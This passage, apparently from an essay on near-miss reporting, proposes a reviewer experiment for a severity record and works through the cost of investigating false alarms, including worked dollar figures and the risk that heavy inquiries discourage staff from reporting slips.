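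Researchers could test the record by giving reviewers the same log with different endings. Half the reviewers would fill in the five entries and half would give a single severity score. If the record works, the ending should affect the entry for credible harm less than it affects the single score, and reviewers using the record should agree with each other at least as often as those giving a score. The record might fail because people who have just written "a morning's work" under actual harm may choose a lower figure for credible harm. Researchers could then try changing the order of the entries or assigning them to different people.

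### What false alarms cost

Taking near-misses more seriously means investigating some that turn out not to matter. Suppose an investigation costs $2,000, and finding a real weakness removes a 10% chance of losing $500,000, which saves $50,000 on average. Investigating is then worthwhile if more than one event in 25 reveals such a weakness. If only two in 100 do, investigating all 100 costs $200,000 and saves $100,000. If the possible loss is $5 million, the threshold falls to one event in 250.

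The entry about whether the barrier would work again can make this cheaper. Suppose the company first checks the barrier for each of the 100 events, for example by trying to restore a database, at $100 per check. If the checks clear 90 events and both real weaknesses are among the other ten, the company spends $10,000 on checks and $20,000 on investigations, and still saves $100,000. If the checks missed one of the two weaknesses, the company would save only $50,000, which is still more than the $30,000 it spent.

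False alarms also use up people's attention, as the constant conflict alerts in the control tower near Washington may have done. Staff who see every harmless slip lead to a long inquiry have a reason to stop reporting slips. If the inquiry also goes to their superiors, Morris and Moore's findings suggest that those who do report may learn less from the event. For most small events with a tested barrier, it is probably enough to count the event without holding an inquiry.
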